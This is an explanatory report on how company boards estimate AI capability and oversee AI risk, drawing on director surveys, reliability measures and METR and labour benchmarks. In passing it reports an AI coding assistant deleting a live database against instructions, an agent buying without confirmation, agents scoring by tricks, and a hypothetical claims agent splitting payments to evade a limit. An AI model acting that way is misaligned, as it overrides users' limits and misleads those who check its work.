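# How corporate boards oversee AI risk: directors' estimates of AI capability and the limits of governance frameworks

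## What a board does and why it needs to know what AI can do

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for a company. It appoints the chief executive, approves the company's strategy and larger spending, and decides how much risk the company will accept. Many of those decisions now concern artificial intelligence (AI): whether to use it, what to spend on it, which tasks to hand over to it and what limits to set. Directors cannot judge any of these without some estimate of what AI systems can do. But most directors work for the company only part-time and get much of that estimate from the managers whose plans they have to question.

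*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites official data showing that 42% of US companies with 250 or more employees used AI in August 2026, up from 33% in January. The survey question is whether the business used AI in any business function in the past two weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so a firm with one chatbot in its marketing team counts the same as a bank that lets AI approve loans.

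### The board and management

The usual description of a board's job comes from the UK's Cadbury Committee, which wrote it in 1992. The Financial Reporting Council (2014), the regulator that maintains the UK's governance code for listed companies, called it the classic definition. Shareholders appoint the directors and the auditors. The board sets the company's strategic aims, provides the leadership to put them into effect and supervises management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives who run the company.

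Under the Financial Reporting Council's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), the chief executive proposes a strategy and delivers the one the board agrees. The board oversees management by finding out what it is doing, questioning it and stepping in when needed. It does not choose the software or read the error logs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose principles of corporate governance serve as an international standard, counts monitoring managers' performance among a board's chief responsibilities and also expects the board to oversee risk management.

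In Britain and the United States, executives and non-executive directors sit together on a single board. Companies in Germany and some other countries have a supervisory board above a separate management board. Non-executive directors have no management job in the company and usually serve part-time. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code* (2018), they should challenge management constructively, give strategic guidance, offer specialist advice and hold management to account. American companies use the term "independent directors" for a slightly narrower group, because stock exchange rules also exclude people with certain other ties to the company.

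The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index* (2025) reports that the average board in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has 10.7 directors, and that 86% of all directors are independent. Nearly a third of the independent directors are current or former chief executives, and another 28% come from finance. They are 63.6 years old on average and sit on 2.1 public company boards each. They are experienced in business and have other commitments, and few of them will have built or run an AI system.

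The same boards met 7.1 times a year on average. About a third met five times or fewer, and one met 28 times. Directors do much of the detailed work in committees, small groups that each examine one subject and report back to the full board. Audit committees, which oversee financial reporting and in many companies risk as well, met 8.1 times a year on average; the Financial Reporting Council recommends at least three meetings. The full board remains responsible for important decisions, even when a committee has prepared them.

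Before a meeting, directors receive a board pack, which contains the papers for the agenda items. Under the British guidance, these papers should be accurate, clear, comprehensive and up to date, open with a summary, and state what directors have to do about each item. Gearing-Bell, in *Board reporting*, describes research on 1,676 organisations which found that the average pack was 220 pages long in 2025, 27% longer than in 2019. At that length, a director on two boards that each meet seven times a year receives about 3,000 pages a year. Material on AI has to share that space with the accounts, executive pay, acquisitions and all other business.

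### AI agents and the companies that build or use them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task by itself. When a chatbot drafts a reply to a customer, a person still has to send it, but an agent can look up the customer's booking, check the refund rules, cancel the ticket and return the money. This matters to a board because an agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them.

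Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly. In a McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%.

Most of these companies are deployers, meaning they use AI systems that others have built. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable AI models. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital and a retailer that deploy the same image-recognition model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and patients come to harm if the model is less accurate on darker skin. The retailer uses it to process returned goods, and loses money if fraudsters learn to fool it. Both control how they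 use the model but had no control over how the developer trained it.

Directors of a company that deploys AI need to know whether a system does a particular job well enough in their company, with its customers and data. Directors of a frontier developer also have to ask what anyone could do with a new model, including people who want to cause harm, and they may have to ask before anyone outside the company has used it.

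The board of a company that deploys AI cannot leave the matter to its technical staff. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal paper about companies that adopt AI, treats the decision whether to deploy it as part of the board's responsibility for strategy.

Directors making that choice do not want their company to fall behind competitors, but adopting AI carries risks that are hard to price.

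### Capability, reliability and financial return

Directors often confuse three properties of an AI system that need separate evidence. Capability is what the system can do under test conditions. Reliability is how often it does a given task correctly in repeated use. Financial return is what the company gains from the system after paying for it.

Two AI agents that each get 80% of their attempts right can differ in capability and reliability. For example, agent A might always succeed on 80 out of 100 tasks and always fail on the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If each agent tries every task five times, A solves the same 80 tasks every time. B solves practically all 100 at least once, since the chance of five failures in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, but it solves only about 33 of them all five times, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. B looks better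 in a demonstration, but many companies would prefer A for daily work because staff can learn which 20 tasks not to give it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a score. The paper takes the success rate p for each task over repeated runs, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the results over all tasks. The score is 1 for an agent whose outcome on each task never varies and 0 for one that succeeds in half its runs of every task. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36, although their average accuracy is the same.

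Consistency of this kind is one of four parts of reliability in their scheme. They also measure whether an agent still works when someone rephrases the instruction or a software tool fails, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. The harm is especially hard to see in an average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so two agents with the same error rate can expose a company to very different losses.

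Companies have already seen capable AI agents prove unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues cite two that internal assessments had rated as capable: a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. How much reliability a company needs depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable where its output is the final action.

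A system can work well and still cost more to run and check than it saves, so return needs separate evidence. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their company's operating profit to it. That share had barely changed in a year, while the share of companies scaling up AI had grown from 38% to 44%. These are respondents' own judgements, and few of them can have measured the effect. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, found something similar among executives in several countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, so their answers miss most of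 the past year's growth in the use of agents.

### From an AI system to a board decision

Directors rarely watch an AI system at work. What they know about it usually arrives by a path of five steps.

1. **The system acts.** An agent answers a customer, changes some code or makes a payment. If the company keeps good records, each action leaves a trace that someone can examine later.
2. **Staff measure it.** They choose which cases to check, what counts as an error and whether to count a wrong refund of £5 and one of £50,000 as the same thing. A team that checks only final results will miss an agent that reached the right answer by breaking a rule.
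3. **Management reports.** Executives turn the measurements into a few lines or pages of the board pack. The Financial Reporting Council makes the chief executive responsible for seeing that management gives directors accurate, timely and clear information.
4. **Directors form an estimate.** They combine the pack with what executives tell them in the meeting and with whatever they have read, heard or tried for themselves. Non-executive directors who find the information inadequate should ask for more.
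5. **The board decides.** It approves a budget, widens or narrows what the agent may do, orders more human checks, or leaves things as they are.

A mistake made early in the reporting process will reach the board unless someone catches it. If staff test an agent only on easy cases, even an honest executive will report an error rate that is too low, and even a careful director will believe it. The board may also not know that a system exists, because nobody has told it. The British guidance suggests that directors ask whether they know which emerging technologies, including AI, the company uses and whether its suppliers use them too.

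### Overestimates and underestimates

A board that overestimates AI may approve spending that never pays off, cut jobs before the replacement works, or let management remove human checks from a system that still needs them. It may also fail to keep people who can do the work by hand when the system fails.

A board that underestimates AI may turn down an investment that a competitor goes on to make. It may also leave an agent with wide access to payments or customer data and neglect limits, monitoring and emergency plans, because it does not expect the agent to use that access in unforeseen ways. At a frontier developer, the same error could lead directors to accept the release of a model without the safeguards it needs.

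One board can make both errors about the same system. It can expect too much profit and reliability from an agent while giving too little thought to the damage the agent could do. The survey figures on return give some evidence of overestimation, or at least of impatience. Executives who had seen no effect from AI still predicted that it would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. They may be right. Evidence of underestimated risk is more indirect. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk, but a company can manage a risk without writing about it, and its directors may know more than they put in its annual report.

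### An invented example: the insurer

Suppose a home insurer uses an AI agent to assess and pay claims. A customer whose pipe has burst sends in photographs and a plumber's bill. The agent reads the policy, decides whether it covers the damage and, if so, works out the amount and pays it. The agent could pay a claim it should refuse or refuse one it should pay.

The insurer is a deployer. It buys access to a model from a frontier developer, and its own staff have written the agent's instructions and connected the agent to the policy records and the payment system. Most of its board members are non-executive directors. The board meets every quarter, receives a board pack from management before each meeting, and reviews AI risk once a year. If the agent's behaviour changes the week after that review, the board will not discuss AI risk again for almost twelve months unless someone raises it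 sooner.

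## What directors believe about AI and about their own knowledge of it

At its annual review, the insurer's board will judge the claims agent partly by what its directors already believe about AI. Since 2024, consulting firms, a research firm and an association of directors have surveyed directors several times on how well informed they feel about AI, what worries them and how fast they want their companies to move. None of these organizations tested whether the directors were right about what AI can do.

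### How directors rate their knowledge

BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports the consulting firm's March 2026 survey of 274 directors and 351 chief executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. About three-quarters of the companies were private, and 44% of the respondents were in the United States.

BCG asked the directors to assess their understanding of AI. Of those who answered, 30% said they were ahead of most peers, 45% on pace with them, and 23% behind some peers but learning, while 2% were uncertain. BCG combines the first two groups to report that 75% of directors consider themselves level with or ahead of their peers.

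This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a group of directors who judged themselves perfectly could give almost the same result. If 45% are level with their peers, 2% don't know, and the other 53% split evenly between ahead and behind, then 71.5% would be level or ahead. The actual figure is 75%, a difference of about ten directors. People who agree to answer a survey about AI may also know more about it than those who ignore the invitation. The wording makes the result harder still to interpret, because almost everyone is behind *some* peers.

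A comparison with peers also reveals nothing about how much anyone knows. A director can be level with colleagues who know very little.

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) addresses more directly whether boards know enough. The accounting and consulting firm surveyed about 600 directors of listed US companies for the report, published in September. It asked which skills the whole board needed to strengthen to oversee more effectively, and 71% chose AI. Only 23% chose cybersecurity, according to OKdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, a Spanish news report on the survey.

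BCG's 75% and PwC's 71% are compatible, since a director can be as well informed as everyone else and still think the whole board knows too little. A well-informed board might also say it needs stronger skills because AI changes every month, so that answer doesn't prove its present skills are poor. PwC overstates the result in *Board oversight of AI transformation* when it calls AI the board capability "most in need of strengthening", because directors could choose up to three skills and were not asked to rank them.

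The most widely quoted figure comes from an older survey, Deloitte's *Governance of AI*. The accounting and consulting firm surveyed 695 people in 56 countries in January and February 2025, of whom 84% were directors and 16% executives. Two-thirds (66%) said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, compared with 79% in mid-2024. The mid-2024 survey had 468 respondents, so part of the fall could come from a change in who answered. The category is also very broad, since a director who has read widely and tried several AI systems might still call that knowledge limited.

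Some outlets credit the 66% to the wrong firm. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* attributes it to a McKinsey survey of directors. But McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* cites "a global survey of directors" for the figure and separately describes McKinsey's own interviews with directors from 75 boards. It also cites the global survey for the finding that nearly one in three respondents said AI was not on their board's agenda. Both that figure and the wording of the 66% finding match Deloitte's.

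The figure's meaning has also changed in retelling. In *AI in the Boardroom*, published in July 2026, the executive search firm Egon Zehnder wrote that 66% of board members report limited or no knowledge of AI. Deloitte's respondents were describing their boards, not themselves, and they answered in early 2025, so the figure doesn't measure what directors have learned since.

Boards may also report more expertise than they have. *AI expertise on boards*, from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, discusses a large shift in survey results and whether boards were claiming to have AI experts they had not appointed. If so, a rise in self-rated knowledge could reflect a wish to look up to date.

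Together, these answers are reasonable evidence that many directors feel their boards know too little about AI. They do not show whether boards expect too much or too little of AI, because a poorly informed director may do either.

### How fast directors want to move

Directors' hopes for AI are easier to establish than their knowledge of it. Gartner's *80% of Non-Executive Directors Believe Current Board Practices and Structures Are Inadequate* (2024) reports that 91% of non-executive directors saw AI as an opportunity for shareholder value rather than a risk. Gartner also compared several of its own studies and found that boards were more optimistic about AI's value than chief executives and other executives were.

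In the same survey, 80% of the directors said their boards' practices and structures were inadequate to oversee AI. At least 71% must therefore have seen AI mainly as an opportunity and also doubted that their board could oversee it. The division into opportunity and risk is crude because it doesn't account for directors who see a large opportunity and a large risk in the same system.

Gartner (2025) surveyed 330 non-executive directors in April and May 2025 and found that 57% expected investment in AI to benefit shareholders within two years. AI ranked first among investments by this measure, but only one percentage point, or about three directors, ahead of new products and services. Gartner also found that 71% wanted their companies to take more technology risk.

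Other surveys also suggest that boards want faster AI adoption. In early 2025, 53% of Deloitte's respondents said their organisation needed to adopt AI faster, and only 25% were satisfied with the pace. A year later, 61% of the chief executives in BCG's survey said their boards were rushing AI transformation. Directors' answers to other surveys support this claim, though chief executives have their own reasons to complain about pressure from the board.

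However, directors who want to move faster on AI do not necessarily overestimate it. They might press for speed because a competitor has moved first, or because management has done little. One director of a private company told the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) that using AI well had not been a priority and that the board was pushing management to change this. AI agents have also become much more capable since early 2025, so some of the directors who wanted to move faster at that time may have judged better than their cautious colleagues.

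Another explanation, from BCG, is that directors who know little about AI are afraid of missing out. BCG reports that directors with less confidence in their knowledge are more likely to think their company is moving too slowly, but the supporting data are limited. Among directors who were "uncertain of their AI knowledge", 40% were concerned that the pace was too slow, 40% called it inconsistent and 20% thought it was right.

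If these are the same directors as the 2% who answered "uncertain" when they rated their knowledge, there were only about five of them. Two would have called the pace too slow, two inconsistent and one right, which gives exactly 40%, 40% and 20%. In a caption on its website, BCG reports that 80% of boards uncertain about AI find the pace too slow or inconsistent. The pattern might also hold among the 23% of directors (about 63 people) who placed themselves behind some peers, but BCG gives no separate figures for them.

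BCG also found that frustration with the pace was highest among directors with a more permissive view of governance. This would matter more than the fear of missing out, because those directors would be pressing for both speed and light controls. BCG again gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how large the difference is.

### What worries directors

Directors are enthusiastic about AI but also worry about it. In *NACD Quarterly Survey*, Sikora (2026) reports that 65% of 132 directors of listed companies named AI among the top issues on their board's agenda for the third quarter of 2026, up from 27% in the first quarter of 2025. Economic conditions came second in 2026 with 52%, and cybersecurity threats third with 43%.

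Directors answered in the second half of June, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model especially good at finding security flaws in software. Sikora considers the launch a clear reason for the greater concern about cybersecurity, and one director mentioned the model by name.

The sample is small enough that, even if NACD had drawn it at random, chance could move the 65% by about eight points in either direction. That is far too little to explain a rise from 27%. A more serious limit is that NACD asked directors about the next quarter's agenda and let them pick up to five issues. A board that plans to buy an AI agent and a board that fears an attack by one would both choose AI. The figure is good evidence that boards now pay attention to AI, but it does not measure their concern or knowledge.

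PwC asked directly about risk. Directors chose up to three AI-related risks that most concerned them as overseers:

| Risk | Share of directors who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property | 69% |
| Significant investment without clear returns | 44% |
| Overreliance on AI outputs, leading to weakened human judgement | 35% |

The 44% who worry about returns are evidence that directors are not all uncritically impressed by AI. Many of them seem to have noticed the same pattern as the McKinsey survey of companies, in which most respondents could not attribute any operating profit to AI. They may still want to invest, since not investing could cost more.

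It is harder to tell whether directors underestimate the risks, partly because the first category is so wide. At the home insurer, a criminal might use AI to break into the customer database, or the insurer's own claims agent might send one customer's records to another. A director worried about either would choose the same answer, but the board would need quite different safeguards against each. A director could also be alert to the break-in without ever having considered the claims agent's mistake.

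### What chief executives think of their boards

The most direct evidence that boards overestimate AI comes from chief executives. More than half of those in BCG's survey said boards needed to understand the gap between headlines about AI and reality. Nearly 40% said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy. One chief executive wanted directors to "stop watching the fake business news" about what AI can do. One director, however, wanted chief executives to be "more bullish on the transformational potential".

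BCG gives two different figures for the result that matters most here, the share of chief executives who believe boards overestimate the human capabilities that AI can replace. The share is more than a third in BCG's text but 63% in the chart caption on its website. The five possible answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, received 32%, 31%, 29%, 5% and 3%. The two largest shares add up to 63%, and one large share plus one small one comes to a little over a third, so BCG may have added different answers together in the two places. The lower figure is safer to use until BCG corrects the discrepancy.

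The statement that BCG put to chief executives also has a problem, because it combines two claims. They had to say whether their board "overestimates what AI can replace" rather than seeing where AI can realistically support human expertise. A chief executive might think the board has a fair idea of which tasks AI can take over but has given no thought to how staff could work with it, and would then have no clear way to answer.

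Chief executives also have an interest in the answer. According to BCG, they believe 35% of their performance evaluation depends on meeting targets for the return on AI, while directors put the share at 27%. A chief executive who expects to be judged on those targets benefits if others consider the targets unrealistic. It is also convenient for chief executives to think of directors as ill-informed, because the board's job includes questioning their plans.

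The chief executives may still be right to criticise directors, since they see more of the company's AI projects than part-time directors do. But their opinions may also be out of date, particularly if they rest on a project that failed a year ago. BCG does not say that the directors and chief executives came from the same companies, so the directors who rated themselves level with their peers may not be the ones the chief executives criticised.

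Executives who sit on their company's board rate it much more highly than those who rarely deal with it. For *Board effectiveness* (2026), PwC and The Conference Board, a business research organisation, surveyed more than 500 senior executives, and 41% rated their board's overall effectiveness as excellent or good. The share was 95% among executives who were board members and 17% among those who rarely dealt with the board.

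PwC suggests that executives who see more of the board understand its work better. Another possible explanation is that board members were partly rating themselves. Either way, a survey's choice of respondents can make boards look very good or very bad. Chief executives often sit on the board, so we would expect them to rate it generously. Their criticism in BCG's survey therefore deserves some weight, although PwC asked about effectiveness in general and BCG asked about AI.

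### What the sponsors sell

Most of the organisations behind these surveys earn money from the problem they describe. In BCG's announcement of its survey, a partner advised chief executives to lead an AI training session for their directors, and in August BCG published *The CEO's Guide to Closing the AI-Knowledge Gap with Your Board* (2026). PwC offers directors training in AI governance, and Axios lists NACD among the organisations introducing AI oversight certificates and courses. Gartner ends its announcement by directing clients to its guidance.

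The sponsors' interest does not make the answers false. Directors have little reason to invent a need for training, and organisations with different products have found similar doubts about boards' knowledge. That interest matters more for which questions the sponsors asked and how they presented the results. A large gap between what boards know and what they should know makes a good headline, and the captions on BCG's website and PwC's rewording of its 71% both make the gap look larger or more certain than the answers support.

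It is also unclear how well the respondents represent other directors. BCG, Deloitte and Gartner describe who answered, but not how many people they invited or how they chose them. Directors who are enthusiastic about AI, or anxious about it, may have been more willing to take part.

### How a study could score directors' estimates

No published study appears to have asked company directors to estimate specific AI capabilities and then scored their answers against test results. The common claim that boards misjudge AI therefore rests on self-ratings, executives' opinions and experience. One experienced board member, writing in the South African technology publication ITWeb, makes the plausible but untested claim that boards overestimate AI when they discuss strategy and underestimate it when they list risks.

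*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical paper about workers who decide whether to hand tasks to AI, distinguishes the AI's true probability of success, p, from the worker's estimate of it, p̂. A worker who overestimates the AI (p̂ > p) may rely on it too much, while one who underestimates it (p̂ < p) does too much by hand and misses some of the benefit. In the paper's examples, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and workers estimate 70% or 60%.

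A study of directors could calculate p̂ − p for a range of precisely described tasks. It would need to include things that the company wants an AI agent to do and things that it does not want. Suppose a director of the home insurer answered three questions about the claims agent, and staff then tested the agent many times. All the numbers here are invented:

| Question | Director's estimate | Test result | Error in percentage points |
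|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent settle an ordinary burst-pipe claim correctly? | 95% | 85% | +10 |
| How often does it refuse a claim with a forged plumber's bill? | 80% | 70% | +10 |
| How often does it get round a payment limit by splitting one payment into two? | 5% | 25% | −20 |

The director overestimates how well the agent does its job and does not expect it to find a way round a limit. The errors average zero, so a study that published only that average would make the director look perfectly accurate. The average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, is about 13 points. A useful study would report both averages, separately for wanted and unwanted behaviour.

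A survey of directors' estimates of AI capability should also ask how sure they are. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains that well-calibrated people are right about 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence. For each estimate, directors could give a range that they are 80% sure contains the test result. If only half of their ranges contained it, they would be overconfident. Calibration matters to a board because a director who knows that an estimate is shaky has a reason to ask for evidence before approving a budget.

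Practice with AI may not be enough to make people judge their own performance accurately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes findings by Fernandes and colleagues that people performed about three points better with AI assistance but overestimated their performance by about four points. A study could test whether this holds for directors by comparing those who use AI regularly with those who do not.

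The tests would have to use the AI system the directors had in mind, at about the time they answered, because a correct estimate can become wrong when a new model comes out. Chief executives and technical staff at the same companies should answer the same questions. Researchers could then find out whether chief executives who call their boards ill-informed make better estimates themselves. If directors answered both before and after reading the board pack, researchers could also see whether management's papers had made their estimates better or worse.

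Such a study would be harder to run than an opinion survey because companies would have to let researchers test their systems and directors would have to risk a poor score. If the researchers selected participants at random and published the response rate, readers would at least know how many had refused. If they also included BCG's question about peers, they could see whether directors who consider themselves ahead make better estimates.

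## What AI agents can do when measured, and how fast an estimate goes out of date

To score a director's estimate of what an AI agent can do, researchers need a measurement to compare it with. The most widely quoted is the time horizon from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people about two hours. The agent usually needs much less time for a task it can do, and the figure doesn't guarantee that a company can leave it running alone for two hours.

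### How METR measures time horizon

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has five steps.

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228. Each task is self-contained and comes with clear instructions, and a computer can check the result.
2. Skilled people do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
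3. The agent tries every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a good score by a trick instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR reads off an 80% horizon in the same way.

The curve is logistic, which means that it slopes smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If t is the time a person needs, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the agent's chance of success is

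P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). A flatter curve puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% one.

The difference can be very large. In December 2025, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that the model had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%, both measured on an older set of tasks. Those figures imply a b of about 0.58, and extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That last figure is only an extrapolation, and METR publishes no 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short. The home insurer wants its claims agent to be right much more than half the time, so a director who takes "nearly five hours"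 to mean that the agent can work dependably through a morning has overestimated its reliability.

### Why the newest models outrun the tasks

METR's estimates rose from 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The confidence interval for the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate is 5 to 66 hours.

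METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the top of its range, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model's 80% horizon at about four hours. It also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from an index of general capability.

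METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two verdicts are hard to reconcile, though the ratings do show improvement.

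The rate of growth is better known than the current level. METR's figures show time horizon doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to seven months. The doubling time is 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

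### Tests that come closer to paid work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that make them easier for an agent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several of these differences that METR itself acknowledges. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. The insurer's agent, by contrast, deals with customers, a few of whom lie, and the insurer may never recover a payment sent to the wrong person.

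The Remote Labor Index instead uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects together worth $144,000. An agent succeeds on a project only if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, although The Decoder gives 16.1%. When the test came out less than a year earlier, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%. Anthropic has released stronger models since Fable 5.

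Some of that increase comes from better testing. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models more software and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes in *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* that the first round of tests probably understated what models could do. A company that tries a good model with poor tools can likewise wrongly conclude that the model is no use.

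The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. If the insurer used one AI system to check another's claims decisions, and nobody compared a sample with a person's verdict, its board could receive a success rate two or three times too high.

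Models do much better on GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In updated results published with the GDPval paper, the best model won or tied about 74% of the time, and developers have released stronger models since.

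A director could therefore read that AI matches professionals on three-quarters of tasks or fails on five-sixths of them. Both can be true because the benchmarks test different work. GDPval tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations that take a professional about a day, with everything needed provided. Remote Labor Index projects often take several days and depend on specialist design software. Neither resembles the insurer's claims work very closely, though drafting a letter to a customer is nearer to GDPval. A win rate also doesn't show how bad the agent's work was when it lost, which matters a great deal when the agent makes payments.

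Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be unusable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round with six models, including these two newer versions, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

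OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' progress on the work of OpenAI's own researchers. The agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these percentages, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months. The fit is rough because it uses only two points for each month, but the pace is similar to METR's.

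At 80% reliability, the same rough fit moves the horizon only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam also gets 16 minutes from OpenAI's data after allowing for faulty tasks and tools, and reports nine minutes for similar data from Google. Projections from general capability scores had been 33 to 41 times higher. Part of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project. By Naam's account, an expert who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the projections three or four times too high. A board that reads METR's chart as a forecast for its own staff's work is therefore likely to expect too much of AI agents.

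### How quickly an estimate goes stale

If capability doubles every T months, an estimate that is d months old is too low by a factor of 2^(d/T). The table shows the factor for METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, its post-2023 figure of about four, and its post-2024 figure of about three.

| Age of the estimate | T = 7 months | T = 4 months | T = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
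| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |

The blog post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that growth has risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error accounts for a sizeable share of developers' computing costs and they can no longer expand it so quickly. The figures in the right-hand column may therefore be too high for the coming year.

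Suppose the insurer's board reviews AI risk every January and learns that the best agents have a time horizon of two hours. By the following January, the true figure would be 6.6 hours if T is seven months and 16 hours if T is four. If the estimate was already three months old when it reached the board, it would be 15 months old by the next review and too low by a factor of 4.4 or 13. To keep the error within a factor of two, the board needs a new estimate every T months. A fresh figure at each quarterly meeting would be enough at either speed.

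The formula applies to the best models on the market, which may not include the one behind the insurer's claims agent. If the insurer keeps the same model all year, its agent will not get better at reading policies. Fraudsters who forge plumbers' bills can switch to a better model on the day it comes out. The board's estimate of its own agent could stay accurate while its estimate of how good the forgeries are became far too low.

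An eightfold increase in an agent's time horizon does not mean the agent is eight times better at anything in particular. Fithian (2026) re-examined METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

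In some kinds of work, how long a task takes a person hardly affects whether an agent can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

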